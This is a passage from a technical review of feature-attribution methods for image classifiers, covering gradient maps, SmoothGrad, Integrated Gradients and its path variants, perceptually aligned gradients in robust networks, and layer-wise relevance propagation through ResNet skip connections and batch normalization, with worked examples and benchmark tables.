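The gradient of a logit f with respect to the pixels is a list of slopes ∂f/∂x_i, one for each of ResNet-50's 150,528 input values. Backpropagation, which also computes weight changes during training, finds all the slopes in one backward pass, working layer by layer from the logit to the pixels. A ReLU passes a slope on unchanged if its input was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. The addition at the end of a residual block sends the full slope down both the skip connection and the block's layers, and the two results are added where the paths meet again. A gradient map shows the size of the slopes over the photograph.

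### What gradient times input leaves out

ResNet-50 behaves like a linear function as long as its ReLUs keep their on-off pattern and its max-pooling step keeps selecting the same values. In the small region around a photograph x where this holds,

f(x) = W(x)·x + b(x)

The classifier's output is f(x) = W(x)x + b(x), where W(x) is the gradient and b(x) collects the effect of all the constants in the network, such as the offsets of batch normalization. Both vary from image to image. Gradient times input gives the attribution R_i = W_i(x)x_i, which for a linear classifier is w_i x_i. These attributions add up to f(x) − b(x), so they do not account for b(x).

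Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, give an exact expression for the constant term. If c_k are the network's constants, then

f(x) = Σ_i x_i ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_k c_k ∂f/∂c_k

The equation covers skip connections, batch normalization and pooling, so it applies to both ResNet-50 and WideResNet-28-10. Multiplying the image and every additive constant by 3 triples every value in the network, including the logit, because ReLU(3t) = 3·ReLU(t). For any function that scales in this way, the inputs times their slopes add up to the output. The equation follows when the constants are counted as inputs.

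In the two-cue example at (1, 2), the ReLU outputs 0 and both slopes are 0, so gradient times input assigns 0 to each cue and the constant term makes up the whole score of 1. With weaker cues of 0.2 and 0.3, the ReLU is active and the two constants cancel. Gradient times input then assigns 0.2 and 0.3 to the cues, which add up to the score of 0.5. The constant term therefore matters most when a score has levelled off.

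The part of the output that gradient times input leaves out can be large in real networks. Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 into several versions that differed in how well they resisted deliberately misleading changes to a photograph. They then split the gap between the winning logit and that of the nearest competing class into a gradient-times-input part and a remainder. The median size of the gradient-times-input part was about 40% of the median size of the gap in the least resistant version and almost 100% in the most resistant.

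A logit's gradient can also contain a part that has no effect on the label. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. But it adds the gradient of g to every gradient map, and g can be anything. They conclude that a logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own. The problem affects any method that explains a single logit, including the class activation map. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids the problem, because g cancels. So does taking the gradient of the logarithm of the class probability, as *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) does.

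### Why gradient maps look noisy

Gradient maps of ordinary networks tend to be speckled, with little visible relation to the photograph, probably because the gradient describes the score only in a tiny neighbourhood of the image. A score can have steep ripples that hardly change its value. For example, the function t + 0.1·sin(50t) never differs from t by more than 0.1, but its slope swings between −4 and 6. The slope at a single point therefore depends mostly on the ripple and gives almost no information about the overall rise.

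SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the image, each with different random noise ε added:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) Σ_j ∇f(x + ε_j)

In the rippled example, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and enough noisy copies, the average slope is almost exactly 1. SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the network's average score over noisy versions of the image. The smoother map therefore describes a slightly different function from the one that labelled the photograph.

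Smoothing barely changes the gradient of a score that has levelled off. In the two-cue example at (1, 2), adding noise of standard deviation 0.5 to each cue brings the sum below 1 in only about 0.2% of the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad gives each cue an attribution of about 0.002.

### Integrated Gradients

In the two-cue example, the score rises along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 2) but stops rising before the end. Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) adds up the gradients along the whole path. The derivation has three steps.

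1. Connect the baseline x′ to the image x by a straight line, x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 to 1. With a black baseline, the line consists of dimmed copies of the photograph.

2. As α grows, input i moves at the constant rate x_i − x′_i. By the chain rule, the score changes at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∂f/∂x_i, with the slopes taken at the current point on the line.

3. Add up these changes from α = 0 to α = 1. The total must be f(x) − f(x′), and each input's share of it is

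IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Completeness follows because the shares are parts of one total. A ReLU's slope is undefined at its kink, but this doesn't matter if the line crosses such points without running along them.

In the two-cue example, the line consists of the points (α, 2α), so the cues sum to 3α. Both slopes are 1 until α reaches 1/3 and 0 after that. The first cue gets 1 × 1/3 = 1/3, and the second gets 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

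In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points (0.05, 0.15 and so on), the slope is 1 at three of them, so the cues get 0.3 and 0.6. These add up to 0.9 instead of 1, which shows that more points are needed.

With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input differ only because of the network's additive constants, such as biases. If these were all zero, dimming the image toward the baseline would scale every activation by the same factor without turning any ReLU on or off. The gradient would then be the same along the whole path, and the two methods would agree.

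Sarpong and Commey compare attribution methods by their axioms, which are properties one can prove about a method without an experiment. Integrated Gradients satisfies six common axioms.

| Axiom | Meaning | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′) | They are parts of the total change along the line |
| Sensitivity | If image and baseline differ in one input and have different scores, that input gets credit | The other inputs get zero, so completeness leaves everything to this one |
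| Dummy | An input that never affects the score gets zero | Its slope is always zero |
| Linearity | Attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions | Slopes and integrals add up in the same way |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | The formula uses only the function's slopes |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines get equal credit | They move together and have equal slopes |

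Kavak and Wachinger (2026) note in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that once the path is fixed, only one attribution method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. But these axioms hold for every baseline, so they provide no basis for choosing one.

### A black object on a black baseline

The factor x_i − x′_i is zero wherever the image matches the baseline, so black pixels get no credit when the baseline is black. This is a serious problem for a photograph of someone in a black ski mask, one of the cases where Kavak and Wachinger found that the standard method fails. The mask may be the only reason for the label "ski mask", but its blackest pixels get no credit. A white baseline would cause the same problem for white objects.

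Changing the baseline also changes the total attribution, f(x) − f(x′). Completeness holds with either baseline, so checking it does not reveal that half the object is missing from the map. Changing only the path keeps the total the same but redistributes it among the pixels.

Some researchers argue that slopes along the straight line are unreliable because the line passes through unnaturally dark copies of the photograph, which differ from anything in the training data. The line may also cross features of the score that have little to do with the image. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, demonstrated this with a two-input function that has a single bump. They moved the bump in a circle around the baseline, keeping it far from the point they were explaining. The attributions at that point changed substantially whenever the bump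 crossed the line, an effect they call a shadow.

Most remedies change the baseline, the path or both.

| Method | Starting point | Route to the image | Can a black pixel get credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Black image | Straight line | No |
| Expected Gradients | Many training images, averaged | Straight lines | Yes |
| Guided IG | Black image | Pixels with small slopes move first | No |
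| Stick-Breaking Path Integration | Black image | Pixels move on random schedules, averaged | No |
| Blur IG | Blurred copy of the image | Gradual sharpening | Yes |
| Generative flows | Noise computed from the image | Curve from an image generator | Yes |

Guided IG and Stick-Breaking cannot help with the ski mask because they only move each pixel from its baseline value towards its final value. A pixel that starts at its final value never changes, so it receives no attribution. In Blur IG, a black pixel can turn grey in the blurred copy and darken again along the path, so it can receive attribution.

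### Replacing single images with distributions

Murphy and Shrestha's own remedy, Reveal-IG, replaces each image on the path with a distribution of noisy images, which has a mean and a spread for every colour value of every pixel. At the start, every mean is the average colour and the spread is 1 in ResNet-50's input units, so the samples are pure noise. The means then move to the photograph's values while the spread shrinks to 0.25, and the photograph gradually emerges from the noise.

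The method follows the average logit over the distribution instead of the logit of one image. A pixel's attribution is the change in this average from moving the pixel's mean, plus the change from shrinking its spread. The attributions add up to the total change in the average logit, so completeness holds for a slightly noisy photograph but not exactly for the clean one. Averaging also weakens the shadows, because a distant bump contributes little to a broad average.

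Murphy and Shrestha tested eight methods on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, one per class, with a pre-trained ResNet-50. The first two columns below give insertion minus deletion, which is high if the logit rises quickly when the top-ranked pixels are added to a blurred image and falls quickly when they are removed. The third column gives the share of positive attribution that lies on the object, for the 879 photographs with a usable outline. The last column shows how well the attributions of a random set of pixels predict the change in the logit when those pixels are removed.

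| Method | Ranked by size | Positive evidence only | Share on object | Predicts effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.021 | 0.004 | 49% | −0.004 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 | 57% | −0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 52% | 0.020 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.085 | 0.086 | 50% | 0.014 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 | 0.104 | 58% | 0.036 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.177 | 0.100 | 61% | 0.021 |
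| Blur IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 57% | 0.003 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 60% | 0.080 |

SmoothGrad is much better than the plain gradient at finding pixels that matter, but neither shows whether a pixel supports the class or counts against it, because a gradient describes the effect of brightening a pixel rather than the effect of its presence. Reveal-IG has a clear advantage in the two columns that use the sign, but Blur IG does equally well when only the size counts. Even Reveal-IG's 0.080 in the last column is low, so its attributions poorly predict the effect of removing a random set of pixels.

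Integrated Gradients, Guided IG and Blur IG accumulate most of their attribution early in the path, while the image is still far from the photograph, whereas Reveal-IG accumulates most of it late. Reveal-IG is also slower, taking about 1.1 seconds per photograph compared with 0.165 seconds for Integrated Gradients. Its noise is independent at each pixel, although neighbouring pixels in real photographs are correlated.

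### Do paths from image generators help?

Several recent methods generate their path with a generative model, a network that turns random noise into realistic images. Running the generator backwards from a photograph yields a matching noise image, and running it forwards again traces a curve back to the photograph. The images along this curve are meant to suit the classifier better than dimmed copies of the photograph do.

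Kavak and Wachinger object that such methods replace both the black baseline with noise and the straight line with a curve, so either change could be responsible for any improvement. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the curve helps. Some of these methods aim for optimal transport, which moves the noise distribution onto the image distribution with the least total squared distance. If they achieve this exactly, every point travels in a straight line, and the method is Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline.

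To separate the two changes, an ablation removed the generator's contributions one at a time. It first straightened the curve but kept its endpoints, then gave each photograph the noise image that belonged to a different photograph, and finally dropped the generator and used ordinary random noise, with values limited to the valid pixel range. The ablation covered two generators, a flow model called PixelDiT and an older diffusion model, on three datasets and two classifiers.

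One of these combinations was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to recognise 37 breeds of cats and dogs and tested on 1,480 photographs. A good explanation has a low deletion score and a high insertion score, both based here on the class probability.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the plain gradient | 0.197 | 0.396 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.194 | 0.187 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.113 | 0.224 |
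| PixelDiT, original curve | 0.104 | 0.196 |
| PixelDiT, straightened | 0.103 | 0.198 |
| PixelDiT, straightened, another photograph's noise | 0.097 | 0.202 |
| Diffusion, original curve | 0.126 | 0.177 |
| Diffusion, straightened | 0.106 | 0.198 |
| Diffusion, straightened, another photograph's noise | 0.097 | 0.202 |
| One random noise baseline, straight line | 0.098 | 0.207 |
| One random noise baseline, 16 stick-breaking paths | 0.076 | 0.275 |
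| 16 random noise baselines, straight lines | 0.070 | 0.299 |

On the pet photographs, nearly all of the improvement over the black baseline came from starting at noise. Replacing the curved path with a straight line did not make the results worse, and noise from a different photograph worked slightly better than the photograph's own. Averaging over 16 noise baselines helped much more, although it takes 16 times as much computation as a single line. With the same computation, 16 baselines also worked better than 16 different paths from one baseline.

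The results across all datasets and classifiers are less one-sided. The straight line was significantly better than the diffusion model's curve in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. It was better than the PixelDiT curve in 10 and worse in 13, with no detectable difference in the other 25. The PixelDiT curve was consistently better on one of the nine measures. This is good evidence that the curves are not worth the extra computation, but not that they never make a difference. Kavak and Wachinger did not test paths through a generator's compressed internal space, which some other methods use.

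A single score is not enough to rank these methods. In the table, the absolute value of the plain gradient has by far the highest insertion score, but its deletion score is slightly worse than that of Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

Neither 2026 study tested the other's method, but the two methods are closely related. If the spread in Reveal-IG shrank to zero at the same steady rate as the means approach the photograph, its formula would become the average of Integrated Gradients over random noise baselines. The remaining differences are the timing of the noise, the small amount left at the end, and the limits on pixel values. Since both studies found improvements from averaging over noise, they give some support to this shared idea.

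### Why robust networks have gradients that resemble objects

Training the network differently can also make gradient maps clearer, without changing the explanation method. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give a different label. In adversarial training, the network is trained to label each image correctly even after the most damaging small perturbation that a search can find. The gradients of networks trained this way often show the outlines of objects.

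Other kinds of robust training have a similar effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy photographs and averaged its logit gradients over 20 noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does. They repeatedly changed a photograph in the direction that raised the logit of another class. Recognisable features of that class appeared, whereas the same procedure with an ordinary network only adds what looks like noise. The results were imperfect, and a synthesised "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. More noise tended to produce a single coherent object, and less noise produced scattered parts.

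Etmann and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier whose label depends on whether the score w·x is positive. The smallest change to the image x that flips the label has length |w·x| / ‖w‖. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 3 and 4. This length is 5 if the weights are (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the image, 3 if they are (1, 0), and 0 if they are (0.8, −0.6), which are at right angles to the image. The gradient of the score is w, so a robust linear classifier must have a gradient that resembles its images.

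The explanation applies only partly to deep networks. Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 seven times with increasingly strong penalties on steep gradients, which make a network more robust. Networks with higher median robustness had gradients that resembled the images more closely. Within a single network, however, the robustness of a photograph's label had no visible relation to how closely the gradient resembled the photograph. They attribute this to nonlinearity, since the relation was strong in a small network for handwritten digits.

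A different explanation treats the classifier as a hidden model of what images look like. One can read each logit as the logarithm of a probability density, up to a constant:

p(x | class c) ∝ exp(f_c(x))

The gradient of the logit then points towards images that are more typical of the class. If the hidden density is close to that of real roosters, following the gradient for "rooster" should make an image look more like a rooster. Srinivas and Fleuret tested this on an 18-layer residual network. Training that brought the hidden density closer to the real one made the gradients clearer and more useful as explanations, and training that moved it away had the opposite effect. The closer match reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.0% to 72.2%. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) also uses a density model of this kind to explain why adversarially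 trained classifiers can generate images.

In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 as both a classifier and a density model. At each training step, the network generated images by following its own gradients with some added noise. Training then raised the density it assigned to real images and lowered the density it assigned to generated ones. The trained network was considerably more robust than an ordinary one, though often less robust than the best adversarially trained networks.

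Grathwohl and colleagues also started from noise and changed it until each network classified it as a car with more than 90% confidence. The ordinary network reached this confidence on images that still looked like noise. An adversarially trained ResNet reached it only on images with some structure, but these were unrealistic. The images for the energy-trained network contained visible parts of cars.

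This network was less accurate, at 92.9% compared with 95.8%, but energy training caused only a small part of the drop. Grathwohl and colleagues had also removed batch normalization, and that change alone raised the error from 4.2% to 6.4%. They later trained such networks successfully with batch normalization. A more serious problem was that training often broke down and had to be restarted with different settings.

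### Are these gradients better explanations?

There is a good argument that gradient maps explain robust networks better than ordinary ones. A gradient always describes the network's behaviour correctly in a small region, but in an ordinary network that region may be too small to matter. In the most robust ResNet-50 of Etmann and colleagues, gradient times input accounted for nearly the whole gap between the scores of the top two classes, so a map of such a network leaves out much less of the calculation.

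But a map can look like the object for reasons unrelated to the choice of label. If the logits contain a shared part g(x) that measures how natural an image looks, its gradient may well trace the outline of a rooster, even though g cancels when softmax compares "rooster" with "hen". The density explanation makes this a real possibility, and Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that researchers need to rethink the use of gradients to explain classifiers. Comparing maps of logit differences would help to settle whether the outline comes from g. Grathwohl and colleagues' cars are somewhat stronger evidence, because they come from raising a probability, which g cannot affect. Still, generating cars does not test whether a heat map identifies the pixels that decided the label of a given photograph.

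The resemblance seems to be more than a side effect of robust training. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained an 18-layer residual network to have object-like gradients without showing it any perturbed images. They took the target gradients from a generative model. Under attack, the network labelled 55.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 60.8% for an adversarially trained one. Even targets that simply pointed towards the average image of each class gave 47.3%. When they added their method to the adversarial training of a WideResNet-34-10, its accuracy under the type of attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 45.8%. These results link object-like gradients to robustness, but they do not show how well the gradients explain a label. An earlier review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020),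 *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, treated the claim that robust networks are easier for people to understand as unconfirmed.

A robust network is also a different classifier from its ordinary counterpart. The 18-layer network with object-like gradients labelled 78.6% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary network. The robust network's maps may explain its own predictions well, but they cannot explain why the ordinary network gave a photograph its label.

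## Passing relevance back through residual blocks

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, changes only the backward pass and, unlike robust training, leaves the network as it is. It starts with the logit and works back layer by layer to the pixels, dividing the amount at each unit among that unit's inputs. The amount that a unit or pixel receives is its relevance. LRP uses only the values that the network computed for the photograph, so it needs no baseline image or path.

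### Sharing in proportion to contributions

A unit j, meaning one position in one feature map, multiplies its inputs x_i by weights w_ij and adds a constant b_j:

z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j

The product x_i w_ij is the contribution of input i. Under the plain rule, each input gets the same fraction of the unit's relevance R_j as its contribution makes up of z_j:

share of input i = (x_i w_ij / z_j) · R_j

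The relevance of an input that feeds several units is the sum of its shares from all of them. Suppose a unit has contributions of 4 and −1, a constant of 1 and a relevance of 2. Then z_j is 4, the inputs get 2 and −0.5, and the constant gets 0.5. Relevance passes through the ReLU unchanged. If we include the constants' shares, the relevance adds up to the logit after every layer, which is the LRP version of completeness.

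In ResNet-50, passing relevance back through the linear layer and the pooling reproduces the class activation map. Continuing to the pixels with the plain rule also reproduces an existing method, gradient times input. Suppose a unit's relevance equals its output times the gradient of the logit with respect to that output, which is true of the logit itself. If the unit is on, its output equals z_j, so z_j cancels and input i receives x_i w_ij times the gradient. If the unit is off, it passes nothing back. Backpropagation computes gradients the same way, so the relevance of each input is also its value times its gradient, and this holds at every layer down to the pixels.

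The rule therefore fails on the two-cue example in the same way. The hidden unit, max(0, 1 − a − b), is off, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance, even though the cues switched the unit off. The relevance still adds up correctly, but it doesn't explain the prediction. The rule only divides up the values that are present, and a zero carries no information about what caused it.

Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing a constant's share among the inputs. In the example, the hidden unit would then receive the whole relevance of 1. Its value before the ReLU is −2, the sum of contributions of −1 and −2 from the cues and a constant of 1. Dividing each term by this sum gives the cues 0.5 and 1 and the constant −0.5. Splitting that −0.5 equally between the cues leaves them with 0.25 and 0.75, while splitting it in proportion to their shares leaves them with 1/3 and 2/3, the same values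 as Integrated Gradients.

### Rules for contributions that nearly cancel

The plain rule also produces very large shares when z_j is close to zero. For example, if a unit has contributions of 3 and −2.9, no constant and a relevance of 1, its inputs get shares of 30 and −29. Most other LRP rules are ways of avoiding such large shares.

| Rule | Change to the plain rule | Share of the 3 | Share of the −2.9 | Total |
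|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 30 | −29 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.4 | Moves the denominator away from zero by ε | 6 | −5.8 | 0.2 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | Multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ | 4.4 | −3.4 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, 2 and −1 | Shares 2 among positive contributions and −1 among negative ones | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| z-plus | Ignores negative contributions | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The epsilon rule limits the shares but loses relevance, 80% of it in this case. With a very large ε, almost nothing reaches the pixels. The z-plus rule is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. It loses no relevance and never produces a negative share from a positive relevance, so relevance cannot grow as it passes back toward the input. But it hides all evidence against the class. In the two-cue example, where both weights into the hidden unit are negative, the z-plus rule could not assign relevance to the cues even if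 the unit were active.

### A justification from Taylor expansion

Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues called the choice of rules "mainly heuristic" in their 2017 paper *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*, and derived some of the rules from a more general principle. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by adding the function's value at that point to its slopes times the distances moved. If the chosen point is a root, where the function is zero, the approximation is a sum of slope-times-distance terms, one for each input.

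A Taylor expansion of the whole network at once works badly because the nearest root is often an image that people can't distinguish from the original, so the difference between the two doesn't explain the prediction. Montavon and colleagues instead expand one unit at a time.

1. Treat the unit's relevance as a function of its inputs, R_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j).

2. Find a root by shrinking all inputs with positive weights by the same fraction until R_j reaches zero. With contributions of 3 and −2, the first input has to shrink by a third, which lowers its contribution from 3 to 2.

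3. Credit each input with its weight times the distance it moved. The first input gets 1 and the second, which did not move, gets 0.

This is the z-plus rule. Its derivation assumes that the inputs are not negative, which is true after a ReLU but not for ResNet-50's input pixels, so the first layer needs a different rule. It also assumes that b_j is zero or negative. With a positive constant, the unit may still be active when all inputs with positive weights have shrunk to zero, leaving no root to find. The hidden unit in the two-cue example has such a constant, +1. Montavon and colleagues kept the constants at or below zero throughout training in an experiment with handwritten digits, but ResNet-50 was trained without this constraint.

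In a deep network, the relevance of a unit also depends on the layers above it. Montavon and colleagues model it as the unit's output times a factor that stays constant while the inputs change. They argue that the factor combines so many units that any one of them hardly affects it, which is plausible but makes the factor only approximately constant. The derivation replaces the choice of a rule with the choice of a root, since different roots give different rules. If the inputs can take any value, for example, the nearest root divides the relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of the inputs' actual values.

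### Merging batch normalization

These rules cover convolutions, pooling and linear layers. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-28-10 also contain batch normalization, which after training is a fixed operation on each channel:

output = γ · (input − μ) / σ + β

The simplest treatment is to pass relevance through it unchanged. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, instead merge it into a neighbouring layer. If the normalization directly follows a convolution with weights w and constant b, a single convolution can do the work of both:

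new weights = γw / σ
new constant = β + γ(b − μ) / σ

For example, let x = 3, w = 2, b = 0, μ = 4, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.5. The convolution gives 6, and the normalization turns this into 1.5. The merged convolution has a weight of 1 and a constant of −1.5, so it also gives 1.5. Merging leaves the network's output unchanged but can change how relevance is divided among the inputs. If γ is negative, merging flips the sign of every weight, and the z-plus rule assigns relevance only to the inputs it would otherwise have ignored.

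Merging works throughout ResNet-50, where every normalization comes straight after a convolution. In WideResNet-28-10, it works only for the second normalization in each block, which follows the block's first convolution. In all blocks after the first, the other normalization comes straight after an addition. It cannot be merged into the next convolution because a ReLU sits between them, or into an earlier one because the skip connection carries the same sum without normalization.

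This normalization has to remain a separate step with one input and one constant. Suppose it halves a value of 3 and subtracts 1.4, which leaves 0.1. The plain rule then assigns 15 times the relevance to the input and −14 times the relevance to the constant. Passing the relevance through unchanged avoids these large factors, but it implicitly gives the constant's share to the input.

Guillemot and colleagues compared merging with bypassing on small networks, including one with seven convolutional layers that labelled 93.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Judging the heat maps by eye, they preferred merging for convolutional networks. With fully connected layers, in which every unit takes all the previous layer's values as input, both methods gave unusable maps.

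### What to do where two signals meet

At the end of a residual block, the network adds the skip connection's signal to the block's own. If these signals are 2 and 1 and the relevance is 3, sharing the relevance in proportion to the signals gives 2 to the skip path and 1 to the block. But if the signals are 3 and −2, they add up to only 1, and sharing a relevance of 1 the same way gives 3 to the skip path and −2 to the block.

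The total relevance is still correct, but the sum of its absolute values has grown from 1 to 5. If this happened at all sixteen additions in ResNet-50, that sum could grow by a factor of 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion.

Otsuki and colleagues avoid this growth by sharing in proportion to the absolute values of the signals. They also tried dividing the relevance equally.

| Split | Signals 2 and 1, relevance 3 | Signals 3 and −2, relevance 1 |
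|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2 and 1 | 3 and −2 |
| Absolute values | 2 and 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Equal | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The absolute-value split keeps the numbers small, but it can give credit to an input that does not affect the result. Suppose the skip signal is a + b and the block computes −b, with a = 1 and b = 2. The signals are again 3 and −2, and their sum is simply a, so b has no effect. Proportional sharing assigns 1 to a and 2 to b through the skip path, and −2 to b through the block, which leaves a with 1 and b with 0. The absolute-value split assigns 0.2 to a and 0.4 to b through the skip path, and another 0.4 to b through the block, so b gets 80% of the credit.

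The skip signal and the residual branch's output can cancel under different conditions in the two networks. In twelve of ResNet-50's blocks, the skip signal is a copy of an earlier ReLU's output and cannot be negative, so the two cancel only when the branch's output is negative. In WideResNet-28-10, no ReLU follows the addition, so both signals and their sum can have either sign.

### The ResNet-50 experiments

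Otsuki and colleagues combined their split with the z-plus rule and passed relevance through batch normalization unchanged. They started from the class probability instead of the logit, which affects only the scale of the map because every rule multiplies the starting value by shares. They confirmed on 100 photographs that the pixel relevances add up to the probability. This is a good check of the code, but the total would match any starting value under any split whose shares add up to one.

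The next test used ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Its metric was the insertion score minus the deletion score, here calculated from the predicted probability with missing pixels set to zero.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.052 | 0.062 | −0.011 |
| Earlier LRP | 0.095 | 0.083 | 0.011 |
| Score-CAM | 0.488 | 0.133 | 0.355 |
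| Grad-CAM | 0.497 | 0.126 | 0.371 |
| Otsuki and colleagues | 0.563 | 0.018 | 0.545 |

For a ResNet-50 trained to distinguish 200 bird species in photographs, the paper's method scored 0.582, and Score-CAM, the best alternative, scored 0.457.

An ablation on ImageNet varied how relevance is split and whether the skip connections that copy their input receive any. When those connections received none, the equal and absolute-value splits both scored 0.510. When they received some, the scores rose slightly, to 0.517 for the equal split and 0.545 for the absolute-value split.

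The final step made a larger difference. The raw maps concentrated too strongly on areas that Otsuki and colleagues considered irrelevant, so they rounded all attributions into eight bins. In a separate ablation, this "heat quantization" raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510. The second figure matches the variants without relevance on the copying connections, so the test probably used one of those rather than the final method. Still, without quantization, the tested variant scored practically the same as Grad-CAM.

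Propagating relevance through the skip connections may therefore explain most of the improvement over earlier LRP, while the advantage over Grad-CAM seems to depend heavily on rounding. A fair comparison would round the other methods' maps too. Rounding also breaks the conservation that the split was designed to preserve, since the rounded values generally no longer add up to the probability.

### Giving credit through units that are off

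The absolute-value split does not help with the two-cue example, where the relevance is lost at a ReLU. Han, Kim and Kwak (2024), in *Respect the Model*, showed how much information such units can hold. They recorded which ReLUs a photograph switched off and which values max-pooling selected, then ran the network on an empty image while forcing the same pattern. ResNet-50 still labelled 56.9% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with 74.4% when it received the photographs as input.

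Their method, sharing ratio decomposition, therefore divides the values from before the ReLU. It also treats all channels at one position as a single vector. If vectors v_1, v_2 and so on from earlier positions add up to v, the share of v_i is

(v_i · v) / (v · v)

Suppose two positions contribute (3, 1) and (−2, 1), which partly cancel in the first channel. Their sum is (1, 2), and their shares are 5/5 = 1 and 0/5 = 0. Using the first channel alone would have given shares of 3 and −2. The other channels often stabilise the division, though the shares can still become very large if the vectors nearly cancel in every channel.

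Han and colleagues report that, on 752 photographs with outlined objects, versions of their method gave the best results for ResNet-50 on locating the object, stability under noise and correlation with the logit. The map's values do not add up to the logit. The method starts from Grad-CAM values at the last layer, subtracts their average over all classes and discards negative results. A unit that is off in that layer still gets no credit, so the method would miss the cues in the two-cue example.

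Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, keep the information from before the ReLU by rewriting the network. They use the identity

ReLU(p − q) = max(p, q) − q

Here p collects a unit's positive contributions and q the sizes of its negative ones. Applied layer by layer, the identity turns the network into a difference f = g − h of two parts with no negative weights. Both parts are monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output. The two-cue example becomes

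f(a, b) = (1 + a + b) − max(1, a + b)

At (1, 2), the score is 4 − 3 = 1. SplitLRP passes back only the first part, 4, so the cues get shares of 1 and 2 and the constant gets 1. Both cues now receive credit, but the shares add up to 4 instead of the score of 1. Passing back the second part as well and subtracting it would reduce both cues' shares to zero again.

The split is also not unique. Adding a to both parts leaves f unchanged and keeps both parts monotone, but the cues would then get 2 and 2. The extra credit therefore depends on how one writes the network as well as on what it computes.

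Nothing cancels within either part, so the numbers grow rapidly with depth, and Zimmermann and Loho repeatedly rescale and shift them. They tested the method on VGG16, an older network without skip connections, and on ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family as ResNet-50. They also built SplitCAM, which multiplies activations by adjusted gradients from the split network. On VGG16, the brightest pixel of the best SplitCAM map was on the object in 93.8% of photographs, compared with 88.7% for the best existing method. The table gives some of the ResNet-18 results. Its last column measures how far the logit falls while the top 20% of pixels are removed, so higher is better.

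| Method on ResNet-18 | Brightest pixel on object | Share of attribution on object | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, last group of blocks | 97.2% | 67.3% | 0.880 |
| LayerCAM, last group of blocks | 97.1% | 66.4% | 0.890 |
| Grad-CAM | 94.5% | 55.4% | 0.829 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 85.2% | 65.6% | 1.737 |
| SplitLRP | 58.7% | 50.6% | 0.697 |
| Random ranking | 44.0% | 42.5% | 1.067 |

SplitCAM performs almost the same as LayerCAM, the method it builds on, and SplitLRP performs far worse than ordinary LRP. Removing pixels in SplitLRP's order lowered the logit less than removing them at random. The coarse maps in the table also did worse than random removal, probably because removing scattered pixels disrupts a photograph more than removing one solid patch. That explanation seems less likely for SplitLRP, which assigns relevance at the first convolution, where the grid is much finer.

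SplitLRP divides relevance equally at every addition, but this is probably not why it did so much better on VGG16. In the ablation by Otsuki and colleagues, the equal split worsened the result by only 0.028.

### Removing the denominators

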